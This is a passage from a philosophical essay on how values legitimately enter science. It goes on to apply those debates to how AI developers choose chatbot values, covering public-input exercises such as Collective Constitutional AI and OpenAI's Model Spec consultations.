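Disagreement doesn't show that all the arguments are equally good. In *The Scientist, Qua Scientist, Is an Ethical Agent*, Kitcher (2024) complains that philosophers of science sometimes write as if disputes about values had no reasonable resolution, a view he thinks very few people hold. But a libertarian who has heard the egalitarian's case and remains unconvinced will still have to live under regulations based on it. In *Concerns about Contextual Values in Science and the Legitimate/Illegitimate Distinction*, de Melo-Martín (2024) calls this worry value imposition. Scientists have no special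 expertise in ethics, nobody elected them, and as a group they don't hold the same values as the public. An ethicist on the committee would supply the missing expertise, but she is no more representative of the public than the scientists are.

### Aims that the public has endorsed

In a 2015 paper on climate models, Intemann argued that value judgements are legitimate when they promote aims that the public has democratically endorsed. On this view, if a legislature funds flood protection for coastal towns, a climate modeller may represent storm surges in more detail than inland droughts, and may prefer to overestimate a surge than to underestimate it. The modeller makes these choices herself, but to serve an aim that voters' representatives chose.

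This division of labour has a practical advantage because the public could vote on what a model is for, but not on every methodological choice that goes into it. Cabrera's *A Rawlsian Solution to the New Demarcation Problem* quotes an estimate that climate modelling involves "literally thousands of unforced methodological choices".

An aim can also give scientists a reason to distort what they report. Resnik and Elliott describe an argument that critics of the value-free ideal could make about climate forecasts. If six models fit the data equally well, the UN's climate panel might recommend those with middling forecasts, because low forecasts would not convince the public that the problem is serious and high ones might seem alarmist. Although the panel would have to explain its reasons, this looks like a case for keeping some aims out of the choice of model. Many readers would take the middling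 forecast as the scientists' best guess, when the scientists had chosen it partly for its effect on readers. Since all six models fit equally well, the panel could publish the whole range of forecasts.

A public that is wrong about the facts can endorse a pointless aim, such as removing a harmless chemical from drinking water, which scientists could then serve perfectly. Its choices can also reflect prejudice. Intemann warns that simple majority rule tends to neglect the interests of marginalised groups, and in earlier work she proposed that feminist principles should limit what a majority can choose. It isn't obvious what gives those limits authority. If they hold whatever the majority thinks, they rest on ethical argument, as Kourany's values do. De Melo-Martín suggests that the public could agree on limits in advance, knowing that its own procedures are imperfect. Many countries have done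 something similar by adopting a constitution, but a public that saw nothing wrong with its prejudices would have little reason to limit its own choices.

### An ideal deliberation

Between 1900 and 1925, geneticists learned to map genes and cause mutations, and some also looked for genes for crime and "feeble-mindedness". This work became linked to policies of sterilising people and turning away immigrants. Kitcher thinks that even researchers who took these questions over from colleagues should have known better. Because research affects policy so much, he concludes that scientists should not decide alone which questions to pursue.

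He doesn't want to follow a majority's uninformed preferences either. He thinks a judgement that something is a problem, or that a proposal would solve it, is justified if an ideal deliberation would endorse it. An ideal deliberation includes the perspective of everyone affected, with others speaking for infants, animals and people with dementia. Participants assert only what the evidence supports. They all try to understand one another and to reach an outcome everyone can tolerate.

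No one can hold such a meeting, so Kitcher asks scientists to simulate it. A researcher should consider whose lives her work might affect and whether it would damage any of them. If so, she should ask whether the people who would benefit could convince the likely victims that the work was worth doing. The simulated conversation excludes prejudice and false beliefs by definition. A divided public may also find it easier to reach an outcome everyone can tolerate than one everyone prefers, although in some disputes even a tolerable outcome may be impossible.

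One objection to relying on ideal deliberation is that real people have not agreed to anything. Cabrera reports Arnon Keren's argument that imaginary deliberations may help us find good answers but lack the authority of an actual democratic decision. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly said that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Kitcher presents his ideal as a tool for diagnosis, and it works as one. For example, a toxicologist who compares her advisory panel with an ideal deliberation may notice that the panel includes no night workers.

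A greater worry is that the researcher has to imagine everyone else's views herself. A geneticist in 1910 who had never talked to anyone in an asylum might have sincerely believed that the inmates would accept sterilisation for the good of future generations. Kitcher says that judging what others would accept takes imagination and sympathy, which scientists can develop. But the people most likely to judge wrongly are also likely to be confident in their judgment, and only an inmate could have corrected the geneticist.

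Cabrera proposes a simpler exercise, taken from the political philosopher John Rawls. Scientists should ask which policy self-interested people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their race, sex, wealth or place in society. His example is the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004 after evidence that it increased the risk of heart attacks. When some people taking the drug died during a study and the evidence about the cause was ambiguous, the scientists recorded the deaths as due to "unknown causes", which made the drug look safer. People who didn't know whether they were shareholders or patients would hardly accept a general policy of resolving such doubts in the company's favour. They would reject racist and sexist values for the same reason.

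Kitcher goes further than most in letting moral concerns outrank evidence. The climate scientist James Hansen had good evidence when he warned the US Congress about global warming in 1988. Kitcher says Hansen's conduct would have been ethically excellent even if he had spoken before the evidence was conclusive. That seems right, but it doesn't require relaxing scientific standards. By the reasoning about inductive risk, Hansen could have said that he put the chance of a disaster at 20% and that this was high enough to justify cutting emissions.

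### The public's own values

In *Democratic Values*, Schroeder asks when it is reasonable for people outside science to act on results that depend on scientists' values. He begins with a 1996 study of the global burden of disease, which reported that psychiatric conditions caused 10.5% of the total. The researchers had discounted future losses of health and given extra weight to losses in the middle years of life, choices they described as value judgements. Without these adjustments, the share fell to 5.6%.

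At an illustrative discount rate of 3% a year, a healthy year lost 30 years from now counts as 1/1.03³⁰, or about 0.41, of a year lost today. Depression takes away healthy years soon after it begins, while many of the years lost when a small child dies are decades away. Discounting therefore increases depression's share of the total healthy years lost, even though the amount of depression is unchanged. Giving extra weight to years in middle life also increases that share.

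The researchers could have disclosed this more prominently, but Schroeder doubts that would have helped much. He counts more than ten value choices that noticeably affected the study's results, and few readers could work out how changing several of them together would alter those results. Readers who learn that values influenced a figure, but not by how much, mainly learn to distrust it. It is also impractical for everyone to find scientists who share their values. An environmentalist can turn to an environmental charity, but if everyone did this, science would split along political lines.

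Schroeder therefore proposes that scientists who have to rely on values should use those of the public or its representatives. He calls this imperfect but better than the alternatives. De Melo-Martín describes two corrections that the proposal makes to these values. "Filtering" removes objectionable values, such as racism, and "laundering" fixes values that rest on false assumptions. Somebody has to decide what counts as objectionable, so this proposal also needs some ethical argument.

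If the public is divided, scientists who follow its prevailing values will use some values that a large minority rejects. People in that minority have less reason than the majority to rely on the results. They may still prefer this to having scientists use their own values, because they can campaign to change the public's mind or vote out its representatives.

### Finding out what the public wants

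Scientists who adopt the public's values need to know what those values are. The largest recent survey to ask about priorities for science is *Trust in Scientists and Their Role in Society across 68 Countries*, by Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues (2025), with 71,922 respondents. In most countries, most people trusted scientists and wanted them to be more involved in policymaking. Respondents gave high priority to research on public health, energy and poverty, and lower priority to military technology, which they thought received too much scientific effort.

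These answers could help a government divide a research budget. They are less useful to a toxicologist, because hardly anyone opposes public health in general and the survey did not ask how many jobs people would give up for it. Respondents also answered alone, without having to hear from a soldier or a laid-off worker, defend their ranking, or learn what would be lost by following it. A survey may therefore record opinions that people have never examined.

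Deliberation can change such opinions. For *Effect of Public Deliberation on Attitudes toward Surrogate Consent for Dementia Research*, Scott Kim and colleagues (2011) surveyed about 500 Americans aged 50 or over on whether relatives should be able to enrol people with dementia in medical studies. They then randomly assigned the participants to a day of expert presentations and group discussion, to written information alone, or to neither. Support for allowing relatives to consent rose among the people who deliberated and remained higher a month later.

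A survey taken the week before would therefore have given researchers a somewhat different picture of what this public wanted. The random assignment is good evidence that the day itself changed people's minds, but not that the new opinions were better. The organisers also chose the experts, and other speakers might have moved the group less or in a different direction.

### Who sets the ratio for the solvent

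The regulator at the solvent plant restricts the solvent when the probability of harm exceeds a threshold. That threshold depends on how bad a missed harm is compared with a false alarm. The four proposals and the two feminist empiricist methods differ on how to weigh these two errors.

| Approach | Who sets the ratio | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Longino | The scientific community, including its critics | It has survived their objections so far |
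| Anderson and Clough | The researcher | Evidence, including what illness and unemployment are like for people who have been through them |
| Kourany | Whoever has the best ethical argument | The argument, for example that the cleaners bear the risk while the owners take the profit |
| Intemann | The researcher, within aims set by the public | It serves an endorsed aim, such as preventing cancers caused by work |
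| Kitcher | The researcher, simulating a deliberation | Everyone affected could tolerate it |
| Schroeder | The public or its representatives | It is theirs, once someone has removed prejudice and factual mistakes |

Suppose the town has 100 residents, and a better study has put the probability that the solvent causes harm at 15%. Forty residents think a missed harm is exactly as bad as a false alarm, 35 think it is four times as bad, and 25 think it is 19 times as bad. If the ratio is *r*, the threshold is 1/(1 + *r*), so these groups would restrict the solvent if the probability of harm were above 50%, 20% and 5%. In a vote, they would keep it on the market by 75 to 25. But a toxicologist who averaged their ratios would get 6.55 and a threshold of about 13%, so she would restrict it. Both results reflect the public's values, so under Schroeder's proposal somebody has to choose between averaging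 and voting before the toxicologist can use either.

Correcting factual mistakes can matter even more. Suppose one of the 40 residents thinks that closing the plant would eliminate 2,000 jobs, when it would eliminate 200. If losing 200 jobs is a tenth as bad, then by his own standards a missed harm is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and his threshold falls from 50% to about 9%. A toxicologist who used his original answer would be relying on his factual mistake as well as his values. Anderson and Clough's approach is most useful here because it encourages researchers to check the factual beliefs behind a value and to ask people who have been ill or unemployed what it was like. Former employees who have been both could say which was worse for them, but not how many other people's jobs are worth one person's health.

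Kourany's method does address that question, but its answer depends on who is reasoning. A utilitarian would add up all the losses and might keep the plant open if enough families depend on it. An egalitarian would give extra weight to the cleaners because they are the worst off. A libertarian would want to know whether the company told the cleaners about the risk before they took the job. Under Intemann's proposal, the researcher could avoid this dispute if the law already required her to prevent cancers at work. If it also required her to protect employment, she would again have to weigh one against the other.

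Cabrera's veil of ignorance can also give a more extreme result than he wants. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would follow the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is unemployment if the solvent is restricted and cancer if it is allowed. If cancer is worse, maximin requires restricting the solvent whether the probability of harm is 15% or one in a million. Rawls recommended maximin only under certain conditions, one of which is that nobody has reliable probabilities, so a toxicologist who trusts her estimate of 15% would have to set the rule aside. Cabrera accepts that the details of such trade-offs depend on the case.

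Unlike these calculations, a real deliberation could change the options. Once the night cleaners had explained that the ventilation goes off at ten, somebody would probably suggest leaving it on. If that cut the harm to a third, missing the harm would be three times as bad as a false alarm instead of nine. The threshold would rise from 10% to 25%, so the plant could stay open at a probability of 15%. A toxicologist simulating the conversation in her office would find this solution only if she already knew about the ventilation.

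### Bisphenol A

Bisphenol A (BPA), a real chemical, has caused a similar dispute. It is used in many products, including the lining of food cans, and acts in the body somewhat like the hormone oestrogen. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that people's exposure to BPA at the time was safe. As Resnik and Elliott recount, the agency relied largely on two studies that followed the standard methods for regulatory testing, while its critics preferred academic studies that used newer methods and found evidence of possible harm. Each side suspected the other of letting its values, financial or environmental, distort its work. The agency and academic scientists then carried out a large joint study using both sides' methods, but it did not settle the dispute.

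Resnik and Elliott use the case to argue that no single criterion can separate good influences of values from bad ones, because values enter research at too many points and in too many ways. They propose judging a study by 18 norms, including honesty, rigour, transparency, social responsibility and consultation with those affected, and they supply a list of questions for doing so. They compare this to a 1993 US Supreme Court ruling that gave judges several factors for deciding whether to admit scientific testimony but made none of them necessary.

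They also say that the difficulty of the BPA dispute supports their approach, because it shows that people have to weigh several norms and use judgement. That is rather generous, since any sufficiently flexible approach would fit a case that nobody could resolve. The stronger argument for a list is that it catches specific faults. De Melo-Martín describes industry studies of BPA that used a strain of rat particularly insensitive to oestrogen. Some included a comparison group given a drug known to act like oestrogen, and even those rats showed no effect. The researchers should have realised from this that they had the wrong rats, but they left the group out of their publications. A reader who asked whether the researchers had fully reported their methods would have found the problem without a theory of legitimate values.

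Resnik and Elliott argue that their norms won't politicise science because they are general enough for people with different politics to accept. That generality also makes the list less useful for choosing values. "Social responsibility", for example, means promoting benefits and avoiding harms. The company chemist and the public health officer could both agree to that and still disagree about whether a missed harm is as bad as a false alarm or nine times worse.

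Wagner (2022), in *No One Solution to the “New Demarcation Problem”?*, reaches a similar view from the history of policymaking. The paper surveys about fifty years of disputes over environmental and health policy and finds several versions of the problem. These differ so much that a single strategy, or criteria fixed in advance, may not be the best way to deal with them.

### Conflicts between legitimate values

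De Melo-Martín thinks philosophers have conflated four worries about values in science: that they distort results, that scientists impose them on everyone else, that they undermine public trust, and that some of them are simply objectionable. In her view, only distortion and imposition require distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate influences, and the distinction is different for each. Preventing distortion requires finding out how a value biases research, whatever the value is, while preventing imposition requires selecting values by procedures that take account of everyone with a stake in the result.

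She argues that the other two worries raise no new problems. People have good reason to distrust value-laden science if its results are distorted or if scientists ignored their interests, and she has already addressed both problems. Racist and sexist values tend to produce biased research, and a fair democratic procedure would exclude them. Other values that people find objectionable, such as a concern for profit, are usually matters of reasonable disagreement.

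The argument about racist values seems too quick. Cabrera imagines a scientist from a dominant racial group who decides how much evidence to demand. One kind of error would harm only a minority and the other only his own group, so he sets his standard to protect his own group. He can do this without misreading or concealing any data. If most of the public shared his priorities and had never agreed to limit them, his choice would seem to pass both of de Melo-Martín's tests, unless the tests already assume that the minority's interests count equally. She would reply that a procedure that ignores the minority isn't fair. That is surely true, but it is a moral claim that the procedure itself can't establish.

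Her account works better for conflicts such as the one over Upper Klamath Lake, in the western United States. A federal project uses the lake to irrigate thousands of acres of farmland, and two endangered species of sucker fish live in it. In 2001 the US Fish and Wildlife Service called for the project to stop taking water from the lake, which would have cost farmers a great deal of money. The National Research Council found no sound scientific basis for the water levels the Service recommended. The Service gave priority to the fish, as the Endangered Species Act required, and the Council did not. The local Klamath Tribes also had a stake in the fish's survival.

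De Melo-Martín assumes that both reports were scientifically sound and notes that both bodies acted under federal mandates. If she is right, both reports would apparently be acceptable under Intemann's proposal, since each served an aim with democratic backing. She thinks it is a mistake to look for a criterion for ruling one side's values illegitimate. She would have scientists state openly which values guided them, and then treat the dispute as a conflict over whose interests should give way and by how much. The farmers and the tribes could negotiate over how much water to leave in the lake in a dry year, though a regulator may have to decide before they agree.

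## Public deliberation about the values of AI systems

A company that trains a chatbot also has to choose between legitimate values, but it chooses for a great many users who will mostly never meet, unlike the farmers and tribes who share Upper Klamath Lake and can argue about its water in person. For example, a question about how many painkillers make a dangerous dose could come from a nurse, a worried parent or a person thinking of suicide, and the company has to decide in advance how its chatbot should respond.

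Chatbots run on language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. A chatbot's value objective is the set of values or principles that its developer trains or instructs it to follow. A few developers have asked members of the public to help choose this objective.

### How values enter a language model

A language model first learns to predict text that many different people wrote. It picks up traces of their values, so the developer's choice of texts influences the model's values. The developer then trains it to respond in particular ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters choose the better response from each pair, and the developer uses their choices to make the model produce more responses like the ones they preferred. Nobody has to write down the values behind these choices, and it can be hard to work out afterwards which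 values the raters applied.

Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, relies more on written principles, which the developer lists in a constitution. A model compares pairs of responses under instructions such as "choose the response that is most respectful", and its choices replace many of the human choices used in training. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a constitution makes a model's values easier for the public to understand and debate than crowdworkers' opaque choices do.

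It is easier to object to a written principle than to thousands of ratings, but the principle doesn't determine how a model will apply it. Two people who both want respectful responses may disagree about whether a chatbot should correct a user's grammar, and how the model interprets "respectful" depends on its earlier training.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a document called the Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company uses it for training, evaluation and governance, and publishes it so that outsiders can criticise it.

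### Why technical skill leaves the choice open

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) divides aligning AI with human values into the technical problem of making a system reliably follow a set of values and the normative problem of deciding which values those should be. He describes a "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like later.

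Gabriel doubts that the two parts are so separate. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximize a numerical reward. This resembles act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. It is less clear how to use this method to build in rights, which forbid certain acts even when they would increase total happiness. An engineer who chooses a training method may therefore narrow the choice of values without meaning to.

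Some researchers have hoped to avoid choosing values by having systems infer them from human behaviour. Gabriel replies that somebody must still decide whose behaviour to include, and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical. He also draws on the distinction between facts and values to argue that we can't learn what we ought to do just by studying what people do or believe. Anderson and Clough would dispute the distinction, because they think experience can count for or against a value, but they could accept his conclusion about behaviour. For example, we would need to hear from wives before we took a record of how their husbands treated them in 1950 as evidence of how husbands should behave.

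In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson applies Longino's and Douglas's arguments to machine learning and reaches a similar conclusion. Many rules fit the past cases that a program learns from, so engineers must add assumptions to choose between them. Johnson follows Longino in arguing that even a preference for the simplest rule can carry social values. For example, when the US Food and Drug Administration approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992, the recommended dose was the same for men and women. Twenty years later, researchers found that women had been taking nearly twice as much as they should, and many still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to make driving dangerous.

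Johnson also applies the argument from inductive risk. An accuracy of 70% is acceptable for a program that detects human shapes to switch on office lights, but the same program should be close to perfect in a self-driving car. Her main case is COMPAS, a program that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 uses of COMPAS and found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

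Computer scientists then showed that several reasonable measures of fairness conflict. Suppose a program assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 500 people in the first group will reoffend but only 200 in the second. In both groups, it flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags will reoffend. In the first group, it therefore flags 300 people correctly and 200 wrongly, so it wrongly flags 40% of the 500 people who will not reoffend. In the second, it flags 120 correctly and 80 wrongly, so it wrongly flags only 10% of the 800 who will not reoffend.

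The program is equally accurate for both groups on two measures, but four times as harsh on the first group on the third measure. As long as the groups' rates of reoffending differ and the program makes mistakes, its designers can't make all three measures equal across the groups, so they have to decide which kind of error matters most. Johnson notes that people on both sides of the COMPAS debate argue from the risk of harm, since the program's defenders think judges would make more biased decisions without it.

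The same reasoning applies to the question about painkillers. Let *p* be the probability that the person asking is at risk. By the rule from the solvent case, a company that thinks a harmful answer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary refusal should have its chatbot refuse when *p* is above 10%. If it thinks a harmful answer is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. A more capable model could estimate *p* better, or find a response that helps the nurse without endangering anyone else, but better prediction would not determine how much worse a harmful answer is than an unnecessary refusal.

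The new demarcation problem, how to tell legitimate influences of values from illegitimate ones, also arises for AI. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* treats the value-free ideal in machine learning as untenable and asks how to judge proposals for solving this problem. Gabriel proposes that developers stop looking for the true moral theory and look instead for a fair process for choosing values. He argues that even if they found the true theory, they could not convince everyone of it, and building it into powerful systems would mean imposing it on people who reasonably disagree.

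### A constitution by public vote

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked members of the American public how a chatbot should behave. The team, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The team supplied 21 example statements, a third of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the team removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, 275 statements remained.

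The software sorted participants by how they voted and found two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The team then gave each statement a score for "group-aware consensus" by multiplying the groups' estimated rates of agreement:

score = *P*(agree | first group) × *P*(agree | second group).

If everyone in the larger group and half of the smaller group agree with a statement, about 82% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.5 (1 × 0.5). The team kept the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would have just missed it, with a score of 0.72.

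*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the result a kind of rule by the majority. This is a little unfair, since the scoring gave the smaller group something close to a veto. But the scoring protects a minority only if the software detects it as a group. Suppose 2% of the people in each group are blind, and they all reject a principle because it would make responses harder to use with a screen reader. If everyone else likes the principle, it would score 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.96, the highest score any statement in the experiment received.

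The team reworded the chosen statements as instructions and trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's, with no other differences between them. About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public constitution emphasised objectivity and access for people with disabilities more, and the emphasis on access shows that a vote can serve a minority's interests when other people sympathise with them. The two models scored about the same on tests of language understanding (72.3% and 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), which fits Gabriel's view that a system's technical ability does not determine its values. The public model also showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, though the team did not directly measure how faithfully either model followed its constitution.

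Huang and colleagues were encouraged by how little the participants disagreed. They measured the division over each statement as 1 minus the gap between the shares of people who agreed and disagreed, so 0 means unanimity and 1 means an even split. The median was 0.25, which a statement gets if, for example, 85% agree, 10% disagree and the rest pass.

Some of this agreement probably comes from how general the statements were, since hardly anyone opposes a respectful chatbot. Deciding what it should do is harder when respect for a user conflicts with honesty, and the constitution listed each principle separately, without ranking or weighting them. The team says that it left such trade-offs to the model and that these decisions need much more human input.

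### Asking which value is wiser

In a different method, people compare values with each other. Klingefjord and colleagues (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, worry that powerful systems trained only to obey their operators would do harmful things on request, such as wage wars or make addictive products. They propose gathering values from users and writing each one on a "values card". A "moral graph" then links one card to another when people consider the second wiser in the same context.

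In a hypothetical context, a teenager asks a chatbot whether to leave school. The instruction on one card might be to respect her decision, and on a second, to help her work out what she wants from her life. If people judge the second card wiser in this context, the graph records that judgment, and it can record the opposite for a 50-year-old who asks about leaving a job.

Asking people which of two values is wiser resembles the criticism Longino describes more than a vote does, because they have to weigh one value against an alternative. It also allows for the learning Anderson describes, since someone like Diane, who gave up a value after living by it, could say which of the two she now finds wiser. But a link between two values records only the judgement, without the reasons for it. A person who still prefers the value others rejected needs to know why they rejected it before he can answer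 them or change his mind.

Comparisons may also fail to produce a winner. Suppose participants fall into three equal groups, which rank three values from wisest to least wise as follows:

- honesty, kindness, respect for the user's choices;
- kindness, respect for the user's choices, honesty;
- respect for the user's choices, honesty, kindness.

Suppose two thirds of the participants in a public deliberation put honesty above kindness, two thirds put kindness above respect for people's choices, and two thirds put respect for people's choices above honesty. Whichever value the AI developer picks, a majority will think another is wiser. Such cases require a further rule, and people could reasonably disagree about that rule too.

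### Comparing the Model Spec with public opinion

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports pilot studies with around 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (2025), which OpenAI published later, describes an exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. The participants did not read the Model Spec. Each saw between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen because people might disagree about the best response. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses and explained their ranking, in their own language if they wished.

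A separate AI model then ranked the same responses by applying the Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time on average. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of responses, two random rankings would agree on about half of them. OpenAI also warns that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may come from that training, and people who read the Spec themselves might have objected to more of it.

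OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes. In one version of the process, an AI model proposed amendments and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the public's. In another, a researcher read the responses and proposed amendments, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. For example, the researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but the automated version had missed this preference. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest.

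### Whether anyone had to give reasons or answer them

Longino's four norms for scientific communities require places for criticism, uptake of that criticism, public standards and tempered equality of intellectual authority. The organisers of these exercises did not set out to meet the norms, and none of them compares their exercise with the norms. Whether the exercises meet them must therefore be inferred from how the organisers describe their procedures.

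The closest published link is Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, who cite Longino when they argue that developers should make hidden assumptions explicit. They call it "perspectival homogenization" when developers suppress relevant disagreement without good reason. In one of their examples, an evaluator realises that a chatbot's response could expose private information if someone combined it with a dataset her colleagues don't know about. If the evaluators all work alone and the majority decides, her warning looks like an error and is discarded.

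Fazelpour and Fleisher mention Collective Constitutional AI among efforts to avoid a tyranny of the majority. They object that many such efforts still remove disagreement by seeking consensus, and give people who disagree no real chance to talk to one another.

This criticism applies to both large exercises. On Polis, participants could answer a statement they disliked only by voting against it or adding another statement, and they did not have to explain their votes. Huang and colleagues accept that real deliberation might have produced a more reflective public voice. OpenAI did ask for reasons, but participants gave them to the company, not to each other. If a woman in Kenya had a good argument against a ranking that most Americans preferred, the Americans would not have heard it before submitting theirs. OpenAI later published the data, so outsiders can now examine the arguments, but participants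 could no longer reply to them within the exercise.

OpenAI did better on uptake than a regulator that ignores the comments it invites. It said which proposals it had adopted and which it had not, and gave practical reasons for some of the rejections. But its own staff decided whether each objection was good enough, and it never asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. OpenAI also says it is less likely to change rules that are higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override the others. There is a reasonable case for some caution about changing those rules, because participants judged single responses, and someone who sees nothing wrong with one persuasive political message may not have thought about a campaign that sends a million of them. Longino's norm would still require OpenAI to put that argument to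 the participants and listen to their answers.

Collective Constitutional AI did not require Anthropic to adopt the public's constitution for its products. According to *C3AI* (2025), the public supplied guidelines and voted on them. Huang and colleagues then selected, grouped and rewrote the guidelines themselves, and tried to change the wording as little as possible.

Both companies do well on public standards, because anyone can read a published constitution or Spec and complain that a chatbot has broken it. The standards are often vague, though. One OpenAI rule is that its model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum", which the company says people could interpret in many ways. Longino also lets critics challenge the standards themselves. OpenAI's participants could hardly do so while ranking responses without having read the Spec.

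Participants in Collective Constitutional AI had more control over the questions, since they wrote most of the statements. Even so, the moderators removed some proposals that a new constitution could not carry out, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity. This was sensible if the only aim was to train a model immediately. But the proposal's author had raised a serious question about what chatbots should be for, and other participants might have liked to discuss it.

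Each participant on Polis had an equal vote, which is different from the equal intellectual authority that Longino's norm requires. Voting only counts each objection once, whereas her norm requires other people to consider it.

The organisers also decided who could take part. Huang and colleagues screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed that the filter would not distort the sample much, citing a March 2023 survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. By that figure, the filter could have excluded a large minority, including people who will first encounter a chatbot when a bank or a benefits office installs one. OpenAI required participants to read English, a serious restriction for an exercise meant to collect views from around the world.

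Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that a perfectly representative sample would not remove the problem, because recruiting more members of a marginalised group does not guarantee that anyone has achieved the relevant standpoint. They recommend also working with community leaders and advocacy groups. For a chatbot that answers questions about suicide, this might mean asking people who run a crisis line, since a random sample of 1,000 adults could easily include none of them.

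The Polis participants chose most of the statements but gave no reasons for their votes. OpenAI's participants did give reasons, but for answers to questions they had not chosen. A developer could combine the strengths of both exercises fairly cheaply by collecting statements from the public, showing each voter the best objection to a statement, and asking them to vote again. Fazelpour and Fleisher note that people can benefit from disagreement without meeting if they see the reasons of someone who disagrees. In Kim's study of consent to dementia research, opinions changed after a day of presentations and discussion, so it would be worth testing whether written objections also change them.

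Fazelpour and Fleisher point to STELA, a 2024 project by Stevie Bergman and colleagues, as a promising effort to have people discuss rules for AI systems in a structured way. They admit that disagreement takes time and causes friction. A developer might reasonably reserve discussion for the few principles that conflict or that people interpret differently, and use a vote for simpler questions, such as whether a chatbot should be friendly.

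### Users who took no part

Even a developer that met all four norms would differ from a scientific community, because it sets values for users who took no part in choosing them. The primatologists who stopped describing females as passive were revising their own assumption, and they could return to the animals to see whether the new one was better. A user in Nairobi who dislikes a principle that 1,002 Americans endorsed can complain or use another chatbot, but the vote did not include her, and she has no obligation to accept its result.

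Longino's norms are meant to make a community's beliefs better justified, not to show that the community may apply those beliefs to everyone else. To show that, a developer needs something more like Schroeder's proposal that scientists use the public's values, or Kitcher's proposal that they include the perspectives of everyone affected. Under Schroeder's proposal, a company with customers in a hundred countries would still have to decide which public's values to use. Huang and colleagues caution that their sample does not represent everyone whom language models affect, or even the American public as a whole.

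Gabriel considers whether people everywhere already agree on enough values to guide AI systems. Many traditions support human rights for their own reasons, so a developer who relied on these rights would impose less on anyone. However, the rights with the widest support mainly forbid things, such as violence, and give little guidance on what a system should otherwise do. Gabriel also discusses a 2019 review by Anna Jobin and colleagues of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy. The documents disagreed about what the principles meant and how to apply them. Companies had written more of the documents than any other type of organisation, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America.

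A developer could also offer several sets of values instead of one. OpenAI suggests that future work might define several defaults, each reflecting a different outlook, and let people personalise their chatbots within limits. This would remove many disputes, because a user who wants blunt answers does no harm to one who prefers gentle ones. But it would not help with uses that affect other people. If a user asks a chatbot to write 10,000 political messages, each tailored to a different voter's fears, the user's settings are a poor guide to whether the chatbot should agree, because the voters who will receive the messages did not choose those settings.

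## Testing the values of AI systems against evidence

Developers can observe what happens when a chatbot acts on a value objective, however they chose that objective. Suppose a developer instructs its chatbot to be supportive. The chatbot might be curt with users anyway. If another principle requires honesty, the chatbot might be unable to satisfy both when someone asks about a hopeless business plan. Or it might do what the developer intended, and users might make worse decisions as a result.

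Researchers can test whether a model follows its stated values, whether those values give consistent guidance, and whether people are better off when the model follows them. Only the third test bears directly on whether the values are good. A model could faithfully follow a consistent rule such as "Always agree with the user" and still leave people worse off. The other tests also matter, because researchers can't learn much about a value from a model that ignores it.

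This section interprets the results of the studies below as tests of values in Anderson's or Clough's sense. The researchers who ran the studies don't offer that interpretation or draw on feminist empiricism.

### Whether the model follows its stated values

One way to test an AI system's values is to look at its ordinary conversations. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic took a random sample of 700,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the response called for judgement, such as advice about a career. To protect users' privacy, they had a Claude model read the conversations and list the values Claude had shown.

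The researchers defined a value as any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to guide a response. If Claude advised an unhappy employee to reshape his job, for example, that might count as "personal agency". They cite Anderson's earlier book on ethics and economics for the idea of identifying values from how people evaluate things in practice.

The method produced 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness and professionalism, each in about 23% of conversations, and transparency, in 17%. Other values came up unusually often in particular contexts, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Claude supported the user's own values in about 43% of conversations and resisted them in about 5%. In the rest, it acknowledged or reframed them, or the user expressed none. Strong resistance mostly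 occurred when users wanted harmful or unethical content.

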